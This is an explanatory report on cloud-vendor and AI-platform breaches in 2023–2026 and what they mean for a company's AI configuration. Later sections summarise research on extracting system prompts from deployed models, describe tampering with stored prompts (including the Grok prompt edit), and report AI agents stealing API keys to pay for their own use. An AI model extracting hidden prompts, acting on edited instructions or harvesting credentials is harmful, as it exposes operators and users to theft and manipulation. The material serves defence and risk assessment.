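An intruder can sometimes get into customers' accounts without stealing their passwords by using something of the vendor's that customers' systems already trust. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email from customers of Microsoft's cloud service. The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to mark login tokens as genuine. It used the key to create tokens for other people's accounts, and Microsoft's email service accepted them.

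The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it work for business and government email too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people in its 2024 report. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic system for replacing them. The board reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

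Customers could not have prevented this with stronger passwords or a second login check, because the forged tokens bypassed both. They also couldn't rotate the key, because it belonged to Microsoft. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs, which recorded when someone opened messages, and its staff had written an alert for unusual activity. Victims without those logs had no comparable way to notice. If an AI vendor signs its own login tokens, someone who steals the signing key could likewise forge tokens for the vendor's tenants. The number of tenants exposed depends partly on whether the vendor uses separate keys for separate groups of tenants and checks which group each key belongs to.

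In the 2025 Salesloft Drift case, the thieves used tokens that customers had knowingly granted. Drift was a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. To pass on details of potential buyers, it needed access to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Each customer approved this access once, and Drift kept a token that let it return without logging in again.

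Salesloft reported that an intruder had access to its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's threat-intelligence team found that the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. Google told reporters that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce because the tokens were valid.

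The intruder searched the exported records for more secrets, including cloud access keys and passwords, which customers often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them, though it had seen no sign of misuse. The intruder could thus get from Drift into Salesforce, and from there into any system whose key someone had put in a support message. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. Google later advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen, because the intruder had also used some of them to read email.

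Pellam's assistant connects to its order database and ticketing system in much the same way. If the vendor stores a long-lived token for each system, an intruder at the vendor can use the token from anywhere unless that system also checks where the request comes from.

In October 2026, someone used a vendor's own cloud identity in a similar way. Qubole, a platform for processing large amounts of data, works inside customers' AWS accounts. During set-up, the customer creates a role (a set of permissions that another identity can take on temporarily) and allows Qubole's AWS account to use it. To run a job, Qubole requests short-lived credentials for that role.

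*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that an attacker used credentials from Qubole's AWS account to make such requests between October 14 and October 26. In most of the affected environments Wiz examined, the attacker's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. Some customers had stopped using Qubole without withdrawing its access, as Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) also reported. These customers had no reason to notice the old role until someone used it.

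The customers had followed AWS's recommended set-up, which adds a code called an External ID to each request. The code stops one customer of a vendor from tricking the vendor into accessing another customer's account. It offers little protection once a thief has both the vendor's credentials and the codes. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the attacker included an External ID and succeeded. The per-customer token that Fireworks uses for training data in Amazon storage has a similar limit, because it doesn't show whether an intruder is operating the system that issues the tokens.

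The attacker read environment variables and stored secrets, tested whether some of the keys worked, and downloaded files, in some cases entire storage areas. In one part of the attack, the attacker read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes, according to Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer's Data Exposed* (2026). That is too fast for a person to approve or block each request. Sentra, a data-security company, discovered the campaign among its own customers and found that the attacker had changed and deleted nothing, which made the theft harder to notice. All the requests came from a rented server or a commercial VPN, not from Qubole's network, so a rule that accepted requests only from Qubole's usual addresses would have blocked them.

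The number of victims is uncertain. Sentra gives "more than a dozen organizations" in one place and "dozens" of Qubole customers in another. Sentra sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, though Wiz's investigation supports its main findings. AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*, a Russian repost of a BleepingComputer article, adds that BleepingComputer could not find a public statement from Qubole and that the investigators had not specified how the attacker got the credentials. Victims may also have trouble establishing what they lost, because AWS's management logs record that someone took on a role and listed the storage, but record reads of individual files only if the customer has switched on extra logging.

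### Which lessons apply to AI configurations

Several lessons apply directly to a console like Pellam's, because they concern the vendor's access and don't depend on what an intruder steals:

- **Encryption at rest does not protect data from a service that can decrypt it.** SonicWall's download service removed one layer automatically, and CircleCI's running programs had the keys in memory. Pellam should ask who can make the vendor decrypt something, as well as which encryption standard it uses.
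- **Settings need protection even when they contain no passwords.** The readable parts of the SonicWall files could guide an attack on a network, and a list of tool connections could do the same for an AI system.
- **A vendor's keys and identities can bypass the customer's login checks.** Microsoft's signing key and Qubole's cloud credentials both did. Customers can limit the damage by giving the vendor fewer permissions and by recording what it does with them.
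- **Old connections remain dangerous until someone removes them.** When Pellam stops using an AI vendor, it has to withdraw the vendor's access at its own end, because closing the console account may leave that access in place.
- **Early estimates of a breach can be too low.** A customer that may be affected should consider replacing its secrets before the vendor confirms it, since an unnecessary rotation usually costs less than three weeks of exposure.

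Other lessons assume that the customer can replace what the thief took. "Rotate everything" was sensible advice at SonicWall and CircleCI because a new password makes the old one useless. Revoking Drift's tokens worked for the same reason. The advice to LastPass customers also depended on replacement, since nobody could retrieve the stolen vaults, but customers could change the passwords inside them before a thief got to them. This works only partly for the contents of an AI console:

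| What a thief copies | Can Pellam replace it? | What the old copy still reveals or allows |
|---|---|---|
| API keys and connection tokens | Yes, if Pellam can find and cancel them all | Nothing new after cancellation, but the thief keeps any data already taken |
| Access policy and list of connections | Partly, by changing permissions and moving systems | How Pellam's systems fit together, until they change |
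| System prompt | Pellam can write a new one | The old wording and any business rules that still apply |
| Customer chats and training data | No | The names, addresses and complaints in them |
| Fine-tuned weights | Pellam can train a new model, but can't disable the stolen one | A working model, if the thief has everything needed to run it |

Pellam can reduce the harm from a break-in by keeping keys out of system prompts and personal details out of training data. It can still cancel a key that appears in an old chat log, but there is no practical way to replace a shopper's home address that appears there.

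## What happened when AI platforms were broken into in 2026?

In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks twice. The company says the intruders reached customers' keys, billing records and datasets, along with what it calls "incomplete models". The damage spread to some customers because they had given Fireworks access to their own systems. Notion, Uber and Cursor have each described how the breach affected them. Over roughly the same weeks, at least 13 other platforms for AI developers reported security incidents.

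### The two break-ins at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had used them to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. For example, an evaluator may need such a key to use another company's model to judge an answer.

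*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Fireworks AI's security bulletins, dates the first one to October 9. At that point, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers that pass through its service).

The second break-in began on October 23 with a security incident at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder went through that provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. Fireworks said that this "led to additional customer data impact" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day, and 杨 adds that Fireworks has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems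 since October 25.

Companies build and test software on development machines and usually try to keep customers' data off them. These machines either held copies of customers' data or could connect to systems that did, and it is unclear from the published accounts which. Fireworks allows only a small group of staff to enter its production systems, but that rule would not have protected a copy already on a development machine.

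Fireworks links the early October incident to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. It did not say who was behind the second incident, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks has not explained how the group first obtained the company's internal credentials. Until it does, customers can't judge whether the repairs prevent attackers from obtaining credentials the same way again.

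### What the intruders took

Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and published a longer statement on November 9. By then the company had found that the intruder had reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

Reports disagree about which break-in exposed the datasets and models. A Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal ties the quoted phrase to the early October incident. Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" straight after describing the events of October 24. Инк, a Russian business outlet, lists datasets and model weights but describes only the later incident. Bloomberg's version seems the most reliable because it connects the phrase to a particular finding of the investigation, while the other two may be listing everything in the bulletin. A person familiar with the second break-in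 told Bloomberg that it exposed tens of thousands of files, some of them containing customer data.

| Item | First break-in (found October 6) | Second break-in (October 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets from evaluation jobs | Yes | Not reported separately |
| Account and billing information | Yes | Yes, in Greig's account |
| Datasets | Yes, for a limited set of accounts, in Bloomberg's account | Probably, since some of the files contained customer data |
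| Incomplete models | Yes, for a limited set of accounts, in Bloomberg's account | Unclear |
| Prompts and answers from the inference service | No evidence | No evidence |
| Payment card numbers | No, Fireworks does not store them | No, Fireworks does not store them |

Fireworks had no evidence of access to models or datasets when it published its October bulletin, but it had some a month later. If Bloomberg is right, the bulletin was too optimistic. It may still have been accurate if the datasets and models were taken only in the second break-in, but customers who read it in October had no way to tell.

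"Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints saved during training, which Fireworks keeps for 30 days, or models from which the intruder copied only some of the files. 杨 describes the weights as unfinished, which would fit checkpoints, but also mentions fragments of datasets, so partial copying is plausible for at least some of the data. A checkpoint from late in training may work almost as well as the finished model, while a model with missing layers won't work properly, so customers whose models were involved need to know which files were copied and from what stage of training.

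The intruder also reached less sensitive records, including invoices, account balances, credits used, and the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources. If Pellam had named a model "refund assistant", the intruder would know what it was for. Balances and usage records could help someone who resells stolen access pick busy accounts, where heavy extra use is harder to spot.

Zero data retention may have limited the loss. Fireworks says its inference service, its newer training method and a product called Nexus store no customer content by default, and that it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked. If the service deleted prompts and answers, later intruders would have found none to copy. The policy did not cover the keys, datasets and billing records.

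Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary permissions and stopped the intruder from creating new credentials. Without that last step, an intruder with enough access can issue a new key before the company cancels the old ones. Fireworks also disabled customers' own dataset uploads and downloads for some jobs, and moved one of its training services to an isolated environment.

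These measures deal mainly with access and copying. The reports on the two bulletins don't mention any check for changes to stored models. The intruder could run programs on the development machines, not just read files. If Pellam had a fine-tuned model on the platform in October, it should ask whether Fireworks has compared the stored weights with a trusted earlier copy.

### Notion's chat transcripts

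Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. It also used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats into categories for Insights, a feature that helped customers understand how they used AI. The stolen data included chat transcripts from this sorting, according to the notice from Notion (2026).

Fireworks had reported no evidence of leaked prompts or answers, but the leaked transcripts of Notion customers' chats contained both. Fireworks probably left these out because Notion had supplied the chats as a stored dataset, which Fireworks counts separately from live traffic. Customers that rely on zero retention should therefore check whether it covers each feature they use.

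On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the data and found only artificial test material. It still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion contacted the affected customers on November 9.

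Cutting the connection after the first, mild warning was sensible because it protected anything Notion would otherwise have sent later. Deleting the stored data also prevented any further intruder from taking it, but neither step could affect the copies the thieves already had.

The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the separate areas its customers use. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts did not identify their author or workspace, and they left out the results of tool calls, such as documents the assistant had looked up. Notion could still match the chats to its customers, who can review the affected text inside their workspaces.

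Removing labels makes stolen chats harder to exploit, but people often identify themselves in what they write. For example, a manager who asks for help with a letter to a named employee puts both the employee's name and the problem in the transcript. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to rotate any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat during the relevant period. Some of those customers had probably never heard of Fireworks, the supplier Notion had chosen.

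### Uber's driver records

According to David, citing Uber's notice to the attorney general of Iowa, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a separate cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use, not in Fireworks' own storage. Инк reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their information was stolen, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

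The theft took place on October 7, a day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials and started to contain it. Those efforts had evidently not yet stopped the credentials from working at Uber. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connections. A vendor in this position has to find every outside system its credentials can open, and each may belong to a customer who doesn't yet know there is a problem.

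A customer that stores its data in its own cloud can keep its own logs and withdraw the vendor's access without waiting for the vendor. But as the Qubole thefts showed, someone who steals the vendor's identity can usually read whatever the vendor could.

Uber's alerts did not fire. A request with valid credentials can look like the vendor's ordinary work, so an alert would have to react to something else, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusually large download. David recommends restricting each vendor's key to known networks and giving the vendor as little data as possible. Limiting the data still helps if the network restriction fails, because a thief can't read licence numbers the vendor could never access.

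The dates show that Uber's loss resulted from the first break-in, since the second had not yet happened. They don't show which break-in affected Notion or Cursor. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three incidents.

### From a key at Fireworks to a tampered extension at Cursor

Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by SpaceX, used Fireworks to train and run models. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company traces its own break-in to an access key that it had issued to Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out what followed:

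1. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy files from a storage bucket that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The key allowed only reading.
2. The files were records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Some of them contained credentials that nobody had blanked out.
3. Those credentials opened several online business tools that Cursor used. There the attacker found archived code, customer-support data, usage figures, summaries of conversations and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
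4. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. An extension is an add-on that gives a program new features, and this one lets people use Claude inside their code editor.

The attacker's read-only key couldn't be used to change anything in the bucket, but the files there led to other credentials, and one of those allowed the attacker to replace software on its way to users. How carefully a key should be guarded therefore depends partly on what is in the files it opens.

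The session records came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. A coding agent's records are likely to contain secrets. When a developer asks the agent to fix a failing connection, the agent may open the settings file that contains the password, and the log then keeps a copy. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the records affected fewer than 0.05% of users, and the exposed credentials fewer than 0.01% of customers. Even a few exposed credentials could do widespread damage, since a single one with permission to publish is enough to reach thousands of people.

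Cursor's monitoring detected unusual activity before the extension appeared. The company revoked Fireworks' key, rotated exposed credentials and shut down some internal services, but the attacker already had the marketplace credential.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that "at most 5,000 users" potentially received it. That limit is based on requests for particular versions, and the attacker could probably enter far fewer computers. The extension tried to set up lasting remote access, but errors in its code and a lack of administrator rights stopped this on most Windows and Mac computers. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported the day after the attack that the extension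 also tried to collect details such as the user name and internet address.

Cursor first warned about one version of the extension and later added a second. Uninstalling the extension might not end the remote access, so affected users also had to remove what it had installed and rotate any credentials on the computer.

The attacker never changed Anthropic's original extension. When users requested it by name, Cursor's cache, which stores copies for download, supplied an altered version. Anthropic would have found nothing wrong by inspecting its own files. Verifying that users received the right software, or the right model, requires checking the copy that the vendor serves.

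Cursor took the marketplace offline, rebuilt it, and redeployed the systems that run its main service as a precaution. It detected the last malicious activity on November 1. It says the attack did not affect its app, its official updates, customers' code repositories or users in Privacy Mode. Cursor also moved all its inference traffic away from Fireworks, though it accepted that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

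### Wiz's count of affected platforms

On October 30, Wiz, the company that investigated Qubole, published a list of affected companies, with Fireworks as the first entry. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts nine companies that disclosed incidents in October. Wiz added three more by November 3. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts the total at 14 or more by November 7, with a possible fifteenth, RunPod, still unconfirmed.

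Six of the first nine companies had given some indication of how the intruder got in:

| Platform | Date in the list | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | October 6 | Access to credentials |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | October 16–17 | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | October 20 | Extra permissions gained in its build systems |
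| Warp | October 23 | An outside supplier |

Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared supplier that connected the attacks. In their view, the common element in the public reports was a search for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. That fits the first Fireworks incident well, but some of the other cases look different. They link to a report on Warp that describes exposed agent logs and usage data, and to one on Brev, a platform owned by Nvidia, that concerns keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines.

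Wiz did not have enough evidence to blame one group for all the break-ins. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working on an attack together. OpenCode and CommandCode said the attackers were attempting distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. The victims gave these explanations while most of the investigations were still under way. Different groups can also use the same methods, so similar descriptions are weak evidence of a common culprit.

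Wiz found a closer connection between two business customers whose keys leaked through one of the affected platforms. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft, and the same program then kept checking that they still worked. This suggests that one group handled both keys, but both came from the same break-in, so it doesn't link that platform's intruder to the intruders on any other platform.

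Separate groups with the same motive could explain the timing of the break-ins. Stolen access to AI models is easy to resell, so any platform that stores many customers' keys attracts several groups at once. Vendors that share no supplier can therefore also face correlated risk, because they store something the same buyers want.

Wiz sells security products and benefits when companies worry about attacks like these, but readers can check most of its entries against linked statements from the affected companies. The count is less useful as a measure of how common break-ins are, because nobody knows how many similar platforms had no incident, and publicity about the first few cases probably led other companies to look harder. The category is also broad, since Railway and Northflank host many kinds of software besides AI applications. The order of the disclosures doesn't show where the attacks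 started. Wiz dates the activity at Brev from October 4, two days before Fireworks noticed its intruder.

Wiz warned Northflank on October 30, and Northflank told customers to assume that every environment variable was compromised and to replace all their credentials. Some users later reported that strangers had used their AI keys. Zeabur published a full account of its breach and announced that it would close because of it, so its customers had to find a new host as well as replace their keys.

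OpenCode ran a console where people stored API keys for AI models, and intruders exposed some of those keys in mid-October. The company's statement helps explain its users' complaints of fraudulent charges. In their account of OpenCode, Read and McCarthy describe stolen keys but do not mention altered models.

### Braintrust and Hugging Face

Similar thefts had started before October. On May 4, Braintrust, which makes tools that record and assess what customers' AI applications do, discovered suspicious activity in one of its AWS accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). The intruder may have reached secrets that customers used to connect to cloud-based AI models. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its internal credentials and told customers to rotate their API keys.

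The incident involved keys to models, and Paganini does not report that any weights were stolen or that anyone checked them for changes. Braintrust's role still matters for a business deciding which vendors to examine. Pellam might choose a very careful company to host its model and then give the same provider key to a second company that only measures the quality of the answers, and a thief could take the key from either company.

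After its July intrusion, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The reports on Fireworks' bulletins contain no such statement. How reassuring Hugging Face's statement is depends on how the company checked. Searching the logs for suspicious changes can miss an intruder who used a valid account or deleted the records. A stronger method is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with one recorded before the break-in, because changing even a single weight would change the fingerprint. This comparison is reliable only if the older fingerprint was stored where the intruder could not edit it.

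## What can an attacker do with prompts, access policies and keys?

The intruders of October 2026 mostly copied configuration data, and most of the victims' reported financial losses came from stolen keys. A thief can use a key within minutes or sell it. Prompts and access policies are harder to turn into money, but they help an attacker decide what to do next. An intruder who can also edit them can change how a company's AI system treats all of its users.

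### Running models on a stolen key

A model provider accepts a valid key from anyone who sends it and charges the account that the key belongs to. Using a stolen account to run AI models, or reselling access to it, is called LLMjacking. The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

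Read and McCarthy traced two business keys stolen in one of the break-ins. Within 30 minutes of the theft, the attacker tested each key with a single request from a home internet connection, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The attacker tried Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, the older Opus 5.5, which worked. Later checks added only 14 to 120 calls a day to each key, which were easy to miss because the owners were already using both keys heavily.

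Four days after the first test, someone checked which models the first key could use by sending one request to each of a long list. A few hours later, a program looked up the account's usage limits on Amazon's cloud, and the heavy traffic began 22 seconds later. Over 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 calls, of which about 90% succeeded, until the key stopped working. The key's policy allowed calls in any of Amazon's regions, so the thief spread them around the world, and Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6%.

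The second key had restrictions. Infobae reported that the key turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, where a single internet address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded. The restrictions may explain why the success rate was lower than the first key's, but the thief still got more use out of this one. At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful call.

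Other victims have lost far more. In November 2026, Google's threat-intelligence team and its subsidiary Mandiant published findings from several LLMjacking cases that year. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*.

Many people use keys that someone else stole. Google describes "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim faced nearly $1 million in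 charges. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost almost $2, about 30 times as much as in the Wiz cases. The price of a call depends on the model and the amount of text, so the number of calls alone is not enough to estimate the loss.

Even a much lower bill can ruin a small company. KPMG cites news reports of a three-person development team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month. After someone stole its key, the team was charged more than $82,000 in 48 hours, nearly 7,000 times its usual rate.

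An increase of that size is easy to see if anyone is looking, but a heavy user may have more trouble noticing it. In March 2026 a thief took a key from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the thief found the key in an application METR had accidentally exposed. METR's researchers often run very large tests and were used to odd errors and usage limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't receive an unexpected bill.

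Some attackers aim to leave the victim with a large bill, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", according to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. Others use the stolen access to steal more. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found a month-long campaign in which AI agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that the keys worked and pooled them to pay for the agents' own model use. The attackers therefore paid almost nothing to run their models, which makes even targets that yield little money worth trying.

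An attacker can do other kinds of damage with keys to systems other than models. Pellam's key to its order database gives a thief shoppers' names and addresses. Read and McCarthy also link to a social-media report that someone stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored on Railway, though nobody has independently confirmed the report.

### Are system prompts secrets?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the limit still can't exceed it if the bank's payment system checks every transaction. But if only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer might get the chatbot to make an exception,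 even if the prompt never leaks. OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's rules by using the chatbot and seeing what it refuses.

xAI has published the prompts for its Grok chatbot since May 2025, and Anthropic has also made its system prompts public, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, techyes' repost of an article from The Verge.

Many companies nevertheless treat their prompts as trade secrets. A prompt for a specialised service may contain months of work on how to handle difficult cases, and a competitor could reuse it in an afternoon. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls system prompts critical intellectual property. Thieves seem to see some value in them too. In September 2026 Google described thefts of proprietary prompts, models, source code and research from organisations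 in healthcare, government, media and technology, according to SecurityBrief. The thieves took several kinds of material, so it is hard to tell how much they wanted the prompts.

A company can follow OWASP's advice, designing its system so that a leaked prompt would not let anyone in, and still keep the prompt private from competitors for commercial reasons. It also has a legal reason to guard its prompts, since trade-secret law generally protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pellam has less at stake because competitors would learn little from an instruction to be polite about late deliveries, but a dishonest shopper could learn which refunds the assistant approves without asking for a photo.

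### How much outsiders can extract by asking

A store breach matters less to a prompt's secrecy if people can easily get the prompt out of the running system. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built a program that questioned 41 commercial models and learned which approaches worked on each. They count all 41 as successes, but their test was whether a model described its instructions in similar ways when asked repeatedly. Only one model, Grok, gave what they consider the actual text. Another 12 gave detailed descriptions with specific rules, and the other 28 gave little more than a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

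Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement between answers. A model can describe itself consistently and still be wrong, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. "100% success" is therefore a poor estimate of how many prompts an attacker can recover.

Their tests against known prompts are more informative. They measured how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Five assistants in public use averaged 0.70. Among them, Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.87 and OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 0.67. Both are coding tools whose original prompts anyone can read in the published source code.

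In a separate test on four models, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity by only 6%, from 0.72 to 0.68, and slightly increased it for one model. A longer instruction that described common extraction tricks reduced the average by 18%. Pellam could make extraction a little harder by adding such an instruction to its prompt, but the instruction is unlikely to keep the prompt private.

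Li and colleagues tried to extract 150 longer and more complicated prompts from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They wrote or collected the prompts, which ranged from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Attacks worked less well on longer prompts and when the attacker could see only the final answer, not the intermediate steps. The best method recovered an average of 31% of the important keywords, such as the names of tools and the limits on what the assistant may do. Results varied greatly between prompts (the standard deviation was 30 percentage points). A newer model might reveal more or less.

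Similarity scores can also hide serious mistakes. Li and colleagues took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings, then changed it so that the assistant had to refuse each step. One common measure gave the altered version 94 out of 100 because most of the words were the same. An attacker who extracts a prompt by asking for it can't be sure that a particular rule in it is right.

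Even an imperfect copy can help with further attacks. When Li and colleagues included extracted text in commands meant to hijack a chatbot, the success rate rose by at least 6.67 percentage points with every extraction method.

A thief who copies the prompt from the vendor's store gets the exact wording and doesn't have to guess which parts the model made up. The thief can also read the prompts of internal agents that outsiders can't question. The theft leaves no strange questions in Pellam's chat logs because the thief never talks to its assistant. The extra harm is small for a short prompt on a public chatbot and larger for a long prompt that controls several tools or contains business rules.

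### Access policies as a guide for attackers

An access policy can show an attacker which agent to approach. Suppose Pellam has three agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Messages from shoppers | Look up orders and issue refunds |
| Stock agent | Sales figures and supplier prices | Order more furniture |
| Bookkeeping agent | Bank records | Write monthly reports |

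Taken together, the lines of the access policy show an attacker which agent is the weakest point, even though no single line is secret. An attacker who wants money can rule out the bookkeeping agent because it can't make payments. The stock agent can spend money, but strangers can't easily send it messages. The support assistant can pay refunds and reads whatever shoppers write, so the attacker can try to trick it without stealing any key.

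Thieves who have a key but not the access policy have to find out what the key allows by trial and error. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that attackers first used stolen Amazon keys to list the services and permissions available to them. In a May 2026 case that CrowdStrike investigated, the attacker tested the stolen account's permissions and found that it could not use AI models. Shivam reports that the attacker then obtained wider permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The operators of the campaign that Amazon uncovered told their agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access.

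All this testing gives the victim a chance to notice. In the first of the Wiz cases, one computer made more than a thousand calls in under a minute to find which models were available in each region, and few ordinary programs behave like that. A thief with a copy of the access policy can skip much of this work and go directly to the most valuable system. The thief still has to check that the key works, and an old copy may list permissions that the company has removed. The value of a stolen policy is a reasonable inference from how thieves behave without one, but nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves.

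### How an edit changes behaviour without changing code

An intruder who can write to the store can also change how the model behaves. If Pellam uses a stored agent, the platform looks up the current system prompt each time a shopper sends a message and passes both to the model. If the intruder edits the stored prompt, new conversations soon follow the edited version. Pellam's own code doesn't change, so the edit doesn't appear in its code reviews or release records.

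Companies store prompts in a vendor's console so that staff can correct a refund rule in a minute without releasing new software. A company that keeps its prompt in its own code loses some of that convenience, but an intruder at the vendor has no stored prompt to edit.

Changing a prompt has a different effect from changing a policy, because a model usually follows its prompt, while other software enforces the policy whatever the model decides. Suppose an attacker edits Pellam's prompt so that the assistant offers refunds of $5,000. If the policy caps refunds at $200, the payment system will reject them, although the assistant may still promise shoppers the money. If the attacker raises the cap in the policy instead, the assistant will behave as usual until someone persuades it to issue a large refund. An attacker who can change both can instruct the assistant to issue large refunds and raise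 the cap so that the payment system accepts them.

Attackers have changed permissions in real break-ins. In the cases described by Help Net Security, some created new accounts to return later, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. In several others, attackers turned on the victim's AI services, which had been off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a group that tried to use stolen keys to create more keys. A company that cancels only the key it knows about would leave any extra accounts and keys in place.

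### The edit to Grok's prompt

A clear public example of a harmful prompt edit involves Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

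Users noticed the problem, and Grok was answering normally again within hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person could change the prompt so extensively, or why nobody at the company noticed at first. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever changed the prompt bypassed it. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

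After the May incident, xAI added checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change. Publication helps outsiders spot a bad edit only if the published prompt matches the one Grok is using, and someone who can secretly change the live prompt might leave the public copy unchanged.

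The case shows that a prompt edit can affect a service's users almost immediately, but it is weaker evidence of how long a careful attacker could stay hidden. This edit produced answers unrelated to the questions, on a site where people could post them publicly. If it had made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products, users would have had much less reason to complain.

### The writable prompts in McKinsey's Lilli

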